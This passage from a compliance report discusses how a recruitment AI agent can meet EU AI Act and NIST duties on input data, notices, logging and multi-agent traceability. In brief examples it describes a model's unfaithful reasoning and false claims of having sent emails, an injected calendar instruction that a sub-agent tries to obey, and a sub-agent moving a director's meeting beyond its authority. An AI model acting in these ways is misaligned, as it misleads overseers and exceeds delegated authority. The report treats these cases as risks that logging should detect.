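The better reading is that the employer is responsible for the range of sources it lets the agent reach, because it switched on the tool and could have restricted it to certain addresses. The employer could argue that it does not control data the agent chose to fetch, and the words "to the extent" do limit the duty. But on that argument the duty would shrink as agents became more autonomous, which would be odd for a rule about the quality of input. The employer is responsible for much less where the vendor has built in a source that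 customers can neither see nor switch off. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission announced guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, which may settle how far control extends.

On this reading, the event is the agent basing a score on something it fetched. The signal is the address in each read call, which software compares with a list of approved sources. The software blocks any call to an address that is not on the list, and the agent continues without it. The head of recruitment owns the list and justifies each source in one line. For a payroll job, the register is relevant but the networking site is not. The vendor's instructions are a good place to start, because Article 13(3) requires them to include specifications for the input data where appropriate.

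Representativeness needs a separate rule because it can't be judged from a single lookup. An approved source can work well for some applicants and badly for others. For example, if 400 of a week's 500 applicants qualified in the employer's own country and 100 abroad, the register might have entries for 360 of the first group (90 per cent) but only 40 of the second (40 per cent). If the agent treats a missing entry as a doubt about the certificate, it marks down people who trained abroad because of a gap in the register.

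The employer could decide in advance to respond to any difference of more than 10 percentage points between the groups. If the register covered 90 per cent of both groups, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.4 points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 × (1/400 + 1/100)), so chance alone would seldom produce a difference above 10 points and would not explain one of 50. The head of recruitment then stops the agent from using the register for scoring, and a recruiter opens the certificates of the 100 applicants who had no entry. The record consists of the version of the list, the blocked calls, the weekly figures and the decision to drop the register.

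A person still has to judge whether 10 points is the right limit and whether these are the right groups to compare. CVs normally list place of qualification, but a comparison by ethnic origin would need sensitive personal data. Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The article does not require deployers to make the comparison.

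### Informing people who never chose to use the agent

Suppose the employer also lets the agent collect references. A man in another city receives an email asking how reliably a former colleague ran the payroll. He has not applied for anything, and the email is signed "Recruitment Team". Three provisions on informing people could apply to the agent's work, and they protect different people:

- Article 26(7) covers the employer's own workers. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A payroll assistant who applies internally for the clerk's post is one of these workers.
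- Article 26(11) covers all applicants. Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, must inform those people that they are subject to the system's use.
- Article 50(1) covers anyone who interacts directly with the agent. The provider must build in the notice that they are dealing with AI, which under Article 50(5) has to be clear and distinguishable and come no later than the first interaction.

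The referee can rely only on Article 50. The two duties in Article 26 do not cover him, because the decision concerns his former colleague and he does not work for the employer. Those duties also do not apply yet, while the Article 50 duty already does.

Each duty needs its control at a different point. Workers must be notified before the agent does anything, so that control belongs in the activation procedure. The administrator cannot activate the agent for a post open to internal candidates until the HR manager has filed the date and text of the notice to staff. Software can check that this record exists, but someone who knows national labour law has to check whether the employer consulted the right representatives.

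For applicants, the employer can put the notice on the application form and store the version each person saw. Applicants whose CVs a recruitment agency sends by email never see the form, so the control should block the agent from scoring any application that has no record of a notice. Article 26(11) requires the employer to inform applicants but does not mention consent, so scoring can begin once the notice has been sent. It also does not specify when to send the notice. Sending it before scoring is a sensible design choice, because an applicant who first learns of the agent when she is rejected can no longer ask for anything to be done differently.

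Whether an email counts as an interaction under Article 50(1) is open to argument. An applicant is clearly interacting with the agent if it receives and answers their replies, but a rejection from a no-reply address is a harder case. The vendor can avoid the question by including the one-sentence notice in its first email to every applicant.

The vendor should use ordinary software to add that sentence, in fixed wording, after the language model has written the email. If the model were responsible for the sentence and omitted it from one email in 200, ten of the month's 2,000 applicants would receive no notice. A policy check can also block any first email without it. The vendor also has to keep the sentence out of the part of the template that customers can edit, or an employer who prefers a warmer tone may delete it. The record holds the message's identifier and the version and language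 of the notice.

A text search can confirm that the sentence is in the email, but someone has to open the email on a phone to check whether a reader would notice the sentence beneath four lines of legal small print.

The AI RMF does less for the referee. MEASURE 2.8 calls for an organisation to examine and document transparency risks, but it could do so in a memo that he never sees. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited evidence on how organisations manage risks from agents' interactions with people like the referee, "humans who are not using the AI agent system directly".

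### Where the pairing fails

Other pairs have the same weakness, because similar words can stand for different duties. MANAGE 4.3 calls for the organisation to communicate incidents and errors in general to the people concerned. Article 73 requires a report to an authority, but only for a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) limits to four kinds of harm, including a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A company could have an excellent process for telling customers about outages and still fail to report a complaint that reveals a serious incident.

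The AI RMF and Article 9 of the EU AI Act use "risk" differently. Under the AI RMF, an organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the risks may include damage to its own reputation or finances. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the provider has to be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable. If the agent vendor ranks unfair rejections low because few applicants sue, it may have followed its own risk policy, but it has not met the requirements of Article 9. A shared risk file therefore needs separate columns for harm to the company and harm to people.

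The framework also addresses organisations, while the Act addresses legal roles. MANAGE 2.4 combines the ability to deactivate a system and the responsibility for doing so in one outcome. Under the Act, the vendor builds the stop function (Article 14), and the employer assigns oversight to people with the competence and authority to use it (Article 26(2)). Each company could report progress on MANAGE 2.4 even if no recruiter has permission to use the stop function. The table therefore gives every row one owner, but rows such as this one also need a matching entry in the other company's list.

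Following the AI RMF gives no presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, authorities treat a system as meeting the legal requirements that a harmonised standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A vendor that relies on the AI RMF therefore has to show compliance article by article. According to recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's official codes of practice don't give a presumption of conformity either.

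### The European standards so far

Harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (last updated October 2026).

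One standard, EN 18286, is now complete. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning the written policies and procedures a provider uses to make sure it complies. Older guidance still calls it by its draft name, prEN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

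"This standard changes everything," according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It changes a good deal for the agent vendor's procedures, including those for post-market monitoring and incident reports. It does nothing for the employer, who as a deployer has no duty under Article 17. Nor does it establish that the agent's logs, stop function or accuracy are good enough, which are the subjects of other standards. A July 2026 data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists these as still in development:

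- prEN 18228 on risk management (Article 9)
- prEN 18229-1 on logging (Article 12)
- prEN 18229-2 on transparency (Article 13)
- prEN 18229-3 on human oversight (Article 14)
- prEN 18282 on cybersecurity (Article 15)

In the January 2026 drafts that Nannini and colleagues describe, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the rules on oversight are now in a draft with a different number. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, is also unfinished. In October, the European Parliament's research service still counted only one published harmonised standard for the Act.

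To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC now skip the formal vote on a draft if national members approve it at the public enquiry, and they hold comments from the enquiry for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They call this exceptional and temporary. Nannini and colleagues report that it applies to the six most delayed drafts, with completion planned for the last quarter of 2026. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

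### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap

Many vendors hold, or are working towards, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It dates from December 2023, before the Act was final. According to Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text, so it is not one of the harmonised standards.

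BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 point by point and found no counterpart to the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning for conformity assessment. The standard has the organisation evaluate its own performance instead of carrying out post-market monitoring of a system. The Act also requires design checks for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 addresses processes and lets the organisation select its controls. BSI sells standards and has an interest in showing that companies need another one, but anyone with the two texts can check these gaps.

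An agent vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of that work to comply with the Act, such as its assigned roles and data-handling procedures. The parts it lacks mostly concern the agent in operation. If the CV parser fails for six months, ISO/IEC 42001 may lead the vendor to review its supplier policy, while the Act may require a report to an authority by a deadline.

### Will the standards cover agents?

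Nannini and colleagues quote The Future Society, Staes-Polet's organisation, as concluding that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They add that a policy committee of the ACM, a professional body for computing, raised similar concerns in October 2025 about whether existing oversight is adequate.

Neither the drafts nor the Act mentions agents as a category, but the drafts address some of the risks agents pose. The risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is in operation. The cybersecurity draft covers the attacks that tool calls make possible and where in the design to enforce limits on the agent's permissions. It also flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

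This reply is hard to check. Most of the drafts are confidential, and Nannini and colleagues say they infer much of what the standards will contain from what the Act would logically require. They also concede that the main catalogues of attacks on agents, including one from the software security group OWASP, appeared too late for the drafting of prEN 18282. Under the faster procedure, if an expert pointed this out at the public enquiry, the correction might not appear until the second edition. The criticism therefore seems right about the first editions, at least on security. A vendor that follows them will probably have considered its agent's autonomy, but may find no specific test in them for an agent that picks its own sources.

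NIST is also working on this gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the request for information that mentions people who are not using the agent is part of that initiative's groundwork. Responses were due by 9 March 2026 and will inform voluntary guidelines on agent security, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

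Several of the questions match entries in a control. NIST asked how to restrict the environment an agent can reach, how to monitor that environment, and how far organisations have got in undoing an agent's unwanted actions. Good answers would improve the response column of the table, which relies mostly on "hold" and "block" because nobody can recall a rejection that an applicant has read. But the request covers only security, which includes models that misbehave without an attacker if they threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. A register that lacks foreign certificates threatens none of these, so the employer would still need its own 10-point rule.

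## Choosing what the agent records

The auditor who examines the recruitment agent in September has only the records that the agent vendor chose to collect in March. Article 12 of the AI Act governs that choice but leaves most of the details to the vendor.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime (consolidated text from Osborne Clarke). A recruiter's own notes do not meet this requirement because they are not automatic. A debugging mode that an engineer switches on after a complaint does not meet it either, because it does not cover the system's lifetime. The vendor is responsible for complying with Article 12 because it concerns what the system can do. Other articles require the vendor and the employer to keep the logs they control. The vendor's instructions must also describe,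 where relevant, how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs (Article 13(3)(f)).

The system must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk or to a substantial modification
- the provider's post-market monitoring
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

Article 12 does not prescribe log fields or a format for most systems, including recruitment agents. The exceptions are remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

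Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, found that the European Commission's request to the standards bodies has 32 words on record keeping, which require the standards to cover all the elements of Article 12. Article 12 leaves open what to record, and the request adds no further detail.

Software makers have filled the gap with their own lists. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, treats an operator ID and risk flags as mandatory fields. Article 12 mentions neither, though both may well be useful. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) more accurately describes actual practice, in which each system architect derives the fields independently from the legal text. A vendor that derives its own fields should write down why it chose each event, so that an authority can check the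 reasoning as well as the log.

### Events that serve the three purposes

To identify risks, someone has to see what the agent tried to do and what stopped it. Spotting a modification takes a record of versions, and post-market monitoring takes results and errors that software can count. The employer also needs to know who gave the agent its task and who intervened. That leads to nine kinds of event:

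| Event | What the entry contains | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task and requester | The instruction, who or what gave it, and when | Deployer's monitoring |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and policy in use | Spotting a substantial modification |
| Data retrieved | The source, the item and what came back | Identifying risks |
| Action proposed | The tool and the exact values the model requested | Identifying risks |
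| Permission decision | Allow, block or hold, with the rule and who or what applied it | Identifying risks |
| Action executed | The request as the software sent it | Deployer's monitoring |
| Result | The outside system's response | Post-market monitoring |
| Error | The failed step, the message and any retries | Post-market monitoring |
| Human intervention | Who approved, changed, stopped or reversed what, and when | Deployer's monitoring |

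CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European logging standard prEN 18229-1, supports the emphasis on versions. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction has to be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent's version has at least four parts, and the agent vendor fully controls only the instructions and the policy.

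The model's version is the hardest to establish. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on compliance work with a bank, warns that providers of recruitment systems that use other companies' models may not get the technical information they need as evidence. The agent vendor can record the version name that the model company returns with each response, but if the company changes the model and keeps the name, the log will not show the change.

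Punzi and colleagues also describe recruitment systems that convert the CV and the job description into lists of numbers and score the applicant by how similar the lists are. A log of such a system needs to include the version of the converting software and the similarity value, because no readable text explains the score.

Under CEN's definition, an event can also be an expected change that does not happen, such as a missing second page of a CV or a review that no recruiter carried out. Software can record an absence only if someone has specified what should happen, for example that a two-page file should produce two pages of text. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. When the employer switched on web search in April, the agent gained a new kind of source, so its log needed to include the addresses of the pages it opened.

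*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI share. It proposes also recording transfers of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, and who owns the final decision. Article 12 doesn't clearly require any of this, but comparing the declared and observed roles is useful. If the vendor's instructions describe the agent as an adviser, and the log shows that recruiters released all 2,000 of a month's emails unchanged, the agent is in practice making the decisions. A log that left out what the recruiters did could not show this. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a bare log may meet part of the Act's recording duty and still fail as evidence of human oversight.

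### Why proposed and executed actions need separate entries

A log that merges the model's request with what the software then does hides several kinds of trouble:

- **A proposal without an execution.** Suppose the agent tries 40 times in a month to email applicants' current employers, and the policy check blocks every attempt. A log of executed actions shows a quiet month.
- **An execution that differs from the proposal.** The software adds the AI notice to each email, and a recruiter may edit the text. The applicant's complaint concerns the email she received, while an engineer investigating the model needs the one it wrote.
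- **One proposal, two executions.** The email service responds too slowly, the software tries again, and the applicant gets two rejections.
- **An execution without a proposal.** Someone may be using the agent's account, or the software may have a fault.

The permission decision links the two entries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls reconstructing the chain of authorisation a legal obligation for high-risk agents, but notes that the Act prescribes outcomes, not architectures. The claim goes beyond the wording of Article 12, which does not mention permissions. Still, a vendor could hardly identify risky situations without knowing which actions its own checks had stopped. An OWASP security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) is a practical guide. Under that standard, the log for security-critical actions that an AI system initiates should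 contain the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision.

The recorded result of an action has to come from outside the model. The model can write "I have sent the rejection to the candidate" even when the email service returned an error or was never called. The service's own response, with the identifier it gave the message, is better evidence, but it proves only that the service accepted the email. If the applicant's mail server later rejects the email, the software has to add a new entry, or the log will still show a success. For a score, the software can read the value back from the database after writing it, and record what it finds.

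### One entry in full

Each of the 12 tool calls in an application produces separate entries for the proposal, the permission decision and the execution. That makes at least 36 entries per application, or 72,000 a month for the agent. The entry below records the last step for application 417, on the day the CV parser began to drop pages. The example is set in 2028, after the high-risk rules start to apply.

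| Field | Value | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 417-36 | Lets other entries refer to this one |
| Trace | 417 | Groups everything the agent did on this application |
| Time | 1 March 2028, 09:14:07 UTC | Places the action before or after any change |
| Event | Action executed | Separates it from a proposal |
| Task | Screen new applications for payroll clerk | Shows whether the action was within the request |
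| Requester | Recruiter R-08 | Identifies who started the work |
| Agent and instructions | Agent 3.4, instructions 27 | Allows comparison with the version the vendor assessed |
| Model | Name and version from the model company's response | Dates a change of model, if the company announces it |
| Tools | CV parser 5.2, email connector 2.1 | Reveals a supplier's update |
| Policy | Version 14 | Shows which rules existed at the time |
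| Data used | CV file, 2 pages; parser output, 1 page; job requirements 3 | Shows what the agent had in front of it |
| Proposal | Entry 417-34 | Leads to what the model asked for |
| Permission decision | Entry 417-35: allowed by rules 2 and 5 | Shows that the check ran, and on what grounds it passed |
| Action | Sent rejection to applicant 417, stored text M-417 | Preserves what the applicant received |
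| Result | Email service accepted message 8f21, delivery unconfirmed | Comes from the service, not from the model |
| Error | None | Distinguishes a clean run from a blank field |
| Human intervention | None | Shows that no recruiter was involved |

The auditor can see from this entry that the agent read one page of a two-page CV and that the parser was new. If rule 2 checks the recipient and rule 5 checks for the AI notice, she can also see that the policy approved the email without comparing page counts. She can then find all 600 affected applications, without sampling, by searching for every entry with parser 5.2 and unequal page counts.

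The error field is accurate but doesn't help the auditor, because no component reported a failure. The two page counts reveal the fault, and they are in the log only because someone decided to include them. If the entry held only a reference to the parser's output, the auditor could still count the pages, as long as that output still existed.

### Whether to keep the model's written reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they request a tool. For application 417, the reasoning might read: "Six years in payroll, but no certificate. The post requires one, so I will reject." The vendor has to decide whether to store this text as well.

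The agent's recorded reasoning is useful for finding problems. The parser's fault affected about 100 applications a month, so the number of rejections with "no certificate" in the reasoning would have risen by up to 100 in March, and an engineer could have noticed the increase. The reasoning can also show that the agent misread an instruction, for example by treating a desirable qualification as compulsory. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody can audit an agent after release without its reasoning steps.

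That gives the text too much weight. In this example the reasoning is a fair account of what the model received but misses the cause, because the fault was in a tool the model could not inspect. The reasoning can also be wrong about the model itself. The model generates it as text, and nothing guarantees that the tool call follows from it. The agent could be marking applicants down for a gap in employment while writing only about certificates. An engineer can test this by removing the gap from the CV and running the application again. If the score rises and the reasoning still mentions only certificates, the original reasoning left out a factor that affected the score.

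However, such reruns are hard to interpret. Mahale simulated a four-step chain with a known structure. A retrieval and a later tool call each contributed half of the outcome, the tool call copied the retrieval nine times in ten, and the other two steps had no effect. When Mahale changed a step and reran the later ones with fresh randomness, one of the steps with no effect got the same score as the retrieval. When the reruns reused the original random draws, both steps with no effect correctly scored zero, but so did the retrieval in about one run in ten, because its direct effect on the outcome and its effect through the tool call cancelled out.

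Two methods of finding the responsible step also gave different answers. An earlier rule, which selects the last step with a measurable effect, selected the tool call in all 60 trials, while Mahale's method selected the retrieval in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible. In the recruitment case, the first amounts to blaming the email that rejected the applicant, and the second to blaming the CV text that led to the email. Mahale had no live system to test, so these results concern the methods rather than any real agent, but they show that even a complete list of steps does not identify the cause.

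Mahale wants providers to record the random draws so that others can interpret a rerun, but an agent vendor that uses another company's model over the internet will probably never receive those records. A more realistic policy is to keep the model's reasoning, label it as model output, and use it as a lead to check against the retrieved data and the results.

The employer should not copy it into a letter to the applicant either. Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Mahale notes that this right has been in force since 2 August 2026, but the logging and documentation duties that could supply evidence for an explanation start only on 2 December 2027. On Mahale's reading, the right does not cover how the system produced its output. The employer can therefore base its answer on the job requirements, the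 score and the record of who decided.

### OpenTelemetry and Traccia

A vendor can record the agent's work in OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard that engineers already use to follow a request through several pieces of software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one piece of work with a start, an end, a status and descriptive fields. Spans can contain other spans, so application 417 would be one long span containing a span for each tool call.

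OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to fields such as the model requested, the model that responded and the tool. They cover both running an agent and executing a tool. In 2025 the project still classed these conventions as in development, so names could change between releases. Other naming schemes are in use too. For example, Naik and colleagues list fields that begin with "llm.", while OpenTelemetry's begin with "gen_ai.". A vendor should record which release it followed, because a search across two years of logs may otherwise miss entries with older names.

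Traccia is a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry. It captures model calls automatically, can mask personal data, and adds details that ordinary traces lack, such as a risk class and a hash of each input and output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. Traccia also looks for guardrails, which are safety checks around the model, and flags calls that ran without one. Reviewers can record approvals, and the platform exports everything as an evidence package with labels for the relevant articles of the AI Act.

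Naik and colleagues demonstrate this with a loan approval assistant that checks a request for attempts to manipulate the model, scans it for personal data, calls the model and sends the trace to a human reviewer. They report no measurements, including of how many events or missing guardrails Traccia overlooks, how much it slows an agent, or whether an auditor reached a correct finding with its packages. Their other evidence is feature tables in which they rate their product against eight others. The loan example also has a check that blocks unsafe requests, but in their conclusion they describe the platform as mostly in an "observe and alert" mode and leave active blocking of agents to future work.

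The labels need similar caution. An "Article 12" tag on an entry shows which rule the software maker had in mind, but the entry may still lack the information needed to trace a rejection.

Some settings that suit performance monitoring are also wrong for evidence. An engineer looking for slow services can work with a sample of the traffic, but a 10 per cent sample would lose the traces of about 1,800 of the month's 2,000 applications. ComplianceAtlas rightly flags logs that consist only of samples. Traccia's set-up includes a sampling rate and, by default, a limit of ten nested spans. The limit stops runaway software from exhausting the memory. A vendor whose agent calls sub-agents should check that neither setting discards entries.

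Basic tracing takes little time to set up. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a development team installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, in about 32 person-hours over two working days. The team considered Article 12 only partly met, because the tool recorded which customer organisation used the system but not which person checked the result. Article 12 requires the names of those people only for remote biometric identification. A recruitment agent's logs could omit them without breaching that requirement, but the employer using the agent would then have little evidence of who had overseen it.

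### What is public about ISO/IEC 24970

National bodies voted on the draft of this international logging standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final draft stage by June. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Only the European standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity. A standards catalogue lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, well after the late-2026 target that Nannini and colleagues reported.

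VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary from a German engineering association, is the fullest public account of the international draft. Under the draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight all trigger logging. The draft is most detailed on errors, covering the code, message and severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. Entries also include the time, the component and, where privacy permits, the user. The draft imposes no fixed schema, though an annex offers a sample data structure.

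A vendor can already use this as a checklist for error entries. VDE's summary doesn't mention permission decisions or the difference between proposed and executed actions, so a log that follows it could still lack the entries that matter most for an agent. The final text may differ from the draft that VDE summarised.

### Full content or references

Each entry can hold the complete material, such as the CV text and the email, or brief metadata with references to copies stored elsewhere. Storage costs hardly affect the choice. At 24,000 calls a month, complete material at 50 KB a call takes up about 1.2 GB, and metadata at 2 KB a call takes up 48 MB.

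Full-content logs can grow faster than this, because the model receives the whole accumulated text at every step. If each call adds 50 KB and the software stores the entire input each time, the 12 calls for one application take up 3.9 MB instead of 0.6 MB, and a month of logs takes up 7.8 GB. Storing only the new text at each step avoids the repetition, though even 7.8 GB is cheap to keep.

The better argument for recording references is that a full-content log is a second applicant database. Anyone who can read the log to fix a software fault can also read 2,000 people's CVs, and the employer has to find and delete those copies when the retention period ends.

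A reference is useful only as long as the original it points to is kept. If an applicant uploads a new CV and the database overwrites the old one, the reference leads to a document the agent never processed. A hash would show that the file had changed, but nobody could recover the old text from it. The parser's output is even easier to lose, because it may exist only in the agent's working memory.

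The vendor can therefore decide item by item whether to record a reference or a copy. A reference with a hash is enough for material that another system keeps in fixed versions, such as the job requirements. The vendor should store a copy of anything that only the agent saw or that others may change: the parser's output, the web pages the agent opened, the model's proposals and the email as sent. These copies can be kept in a separate store with tighter access. An engineer investigating a slow connection would then see only page counts and version numbers, while the auditor investigating application 417 could open the page the agent read.

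## Linking records across tools, agents and companies

The agent vendor's log covers only its own side of the work. The tools, the model and other agents keep records too, and an investigator may need them, for example to find out whether an email ever arrived. Suppose the recruitment agent invites the next applicant, number 418, to an interview. Seven systems then have a record of some part of the task:

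| System | Who runs it | Its name for the task | Its clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent | Agent vendor | Trace 418 | UTC |
| Language model | Model company | A new request number at each step | UTC |
| CV parser | Parser supplier | Job 90-3371 | Local time, no zone given |
| Applicant database | Employer | A row number and an account name | Employer's server |
| Scheduling sub-agent | Scheduling vendor | Session k7-20 | UTC |
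| Calendar | Office software company | Event 5c1 | Recruiter's time zone |
| Email service | Email company | Message 8f22 | UTC, about two seconds slow |

Nothing about job 90-3371 connects it to applicant 418. Six companies besides the employer run these systems, and none of them has a record of the whole sequence.

### Why the records come apart

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, traces the problem to three features of systems in which agents delegate work to other agents. The first is decision diffusion, which means that no single step is the decision. Applicant 418's interview, for example, results from a score, a list of requirements and the sub-agent's choice among several free hours. The second is evidence fragmentation, because each agent logs in its own format, without a common identifier, and discards much of its working text when the task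 ends. The third is responsibility ambiguity. The recruitment agent has formal authority over the booking but little information about how the sub-agent made it, while the sub-agent controls the booking but has no information about its purpose.

Solozobov also rated four kinds of automated decision system on six kinds of evidence, counting only evidence the system produces without extra logging. Fixed-rule systems scored five out of six, mixtures of rules and machine learning three, machine learning with a human reviewer one, and groups of agents zero. Solozobov based these ratings on analysis, not on measurements of running systems. The zero applies to agents that delegate freely, and Solozobov excludes tightly constrained agents with fixed patterns of delegation. A recruitment agent with one sub-agent and a dozen usual steps falls somewhere between those two types.

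Solozobov also argues that without shared tracing, nobody can attribute responsibility in such a system, however small. This claim is too strong, because an investigator with access to both logs could match one email to one applicant by address and time. This method fails at higher volumes, for example when the parser handles five CVs in the same second.

Practitioners report the same difficulty. In their study of monitoring after release, Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier. They cite research on agents that found communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. The records therefore have to show how events are connected.

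### A task identifier on every call

When the agent starts on application 418, its software creates a task identifier and attaches it to every outgoing request, usually in the header, which holds information about the request. Each request also has its own number and the number of the request that led to it. The sub-agent passes the task identifier on to the calendar and adds its own request numbers. Anyone with access to the logs can then collect every record of the task and use the request numbers to rebuild the sequence.

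Timestamps from different systems are an unreliable guide to the order of events. Suppose the agent's software sent the rejection for application 417 at 09:14:07.0 and received the reply at 09:14:07.8, but the email service recorded accepting the message at 09:14:05.3. By these timestamps, the service accepted the email before the agent sent it. Acceptance must have come between the request and the reply, so the service's clock was between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds slow. The software can store that correction with the trace.

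Some tools ignore identifiers they don't recognise. In that case the agent's software should save the number the tool returns, such as message 8f22 from an email service, next to the call number. An investigator can then trace the call from the agent's log to the email service's log. Tracing a message from the service's log back to the agent's is harder if the service sent the message but its reply never reached the agent.

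The identifier goes to many companies, so it should be a random number rather than an applicant's name or email address. Even a random number gives limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activities could help others identify its user.

### A separate identity for each agent

If the agent logs in to the applicant database with the recruiter's password, the database records the agent's actions as the recruiter's. If the recruitment agent and the sub-agent share an account called "hr-automation", nobody can tell which of them opened a file. Each agent therefore needs its own account, and the employer needs a list of who is responsible for each agent.

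Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outline a possible project on this at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and logs to tie each action to the agent that took it. They propose to adapt existing standards:

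- SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software.
- OAuth issues tokens that give software limited access on someone's behalf.
- SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems.

Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. An employer can do both by giving the agent a permanent name and a short-lived token for each task. The employer can then use the name to find everything the agent did in a year, and a stolen token can do only limited damage because it expires soon.

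The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November 2026 the project had published a summary of them and was still inviting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. At first, the guide will cover agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control the systems they use. It will initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so an employer whose agent receives messages from applicants' own agents will need other guidance.

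### A record of delegated authority

An account identifies the sender of a request but does not show that anyone authorised it. Suppose the sub-agent's account can edit every calendar in the company, while the recruiter may edit only her own. The recruitment agent asks for an interview slot, and the sub-agent moves a director's meeting to make room. Every login is valid, but nobody with authority over the director's calendar has agreed to the change. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

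*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* arranges authority in five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. In a well-designed system, authority narrows as it passes down. The review places the authority check at each tool call, because a broad permission granted at the start does not establish whether a particular action falls within the task.

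To make that check possible, and to explain the action later, the software needs a record of each delegation. Solozobov would have it contain the task and its constraints, what the sub-agent may do, and which agent produced which part of the result. For application 418, it could look like this:

- **From:** the recruitment agent, acting for recruiter R-08
- **To:** the scheduling sub-agent
- **Task:** book one 30-minute interview in the week of 6 March
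- **Allowed:** read R-08's free hours and create one event
- **Not allowed:** open other calendars, or move or delete events
- **Ends:** when the event exists, or after 24 hours
- **Result:** event 5c1, created by the sub-agent

The review also separates the path of authority from the path of information. For example, someone in the office writes "cancel all Friday interviews" in a calendar entry, and the sub-agent reads it and tries to carry it out. The delegation record shows that the sub-agent had no authority to cancel anything, but explaining why it tried requires a second record of where the text came from.

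The review draws on 89 sources, selected from about 180. It concludes that few documented deployments reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. This conclusion rests on published accounts, and companies seldom publish their internal controls. One of the main gaps the review identifies is the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions. The record above also lacks such limits, so a sub-agent allowed to read a few free hours for each interview could piece together most of the recruiter's diary within a month.

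Solozobov expects shared identifiers and delegation records to make four of the six kinds of evidence partly available for groups of agents. The other two, the model's internal logic and the boundary between one decision and another, would remain unavailable. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a working system.

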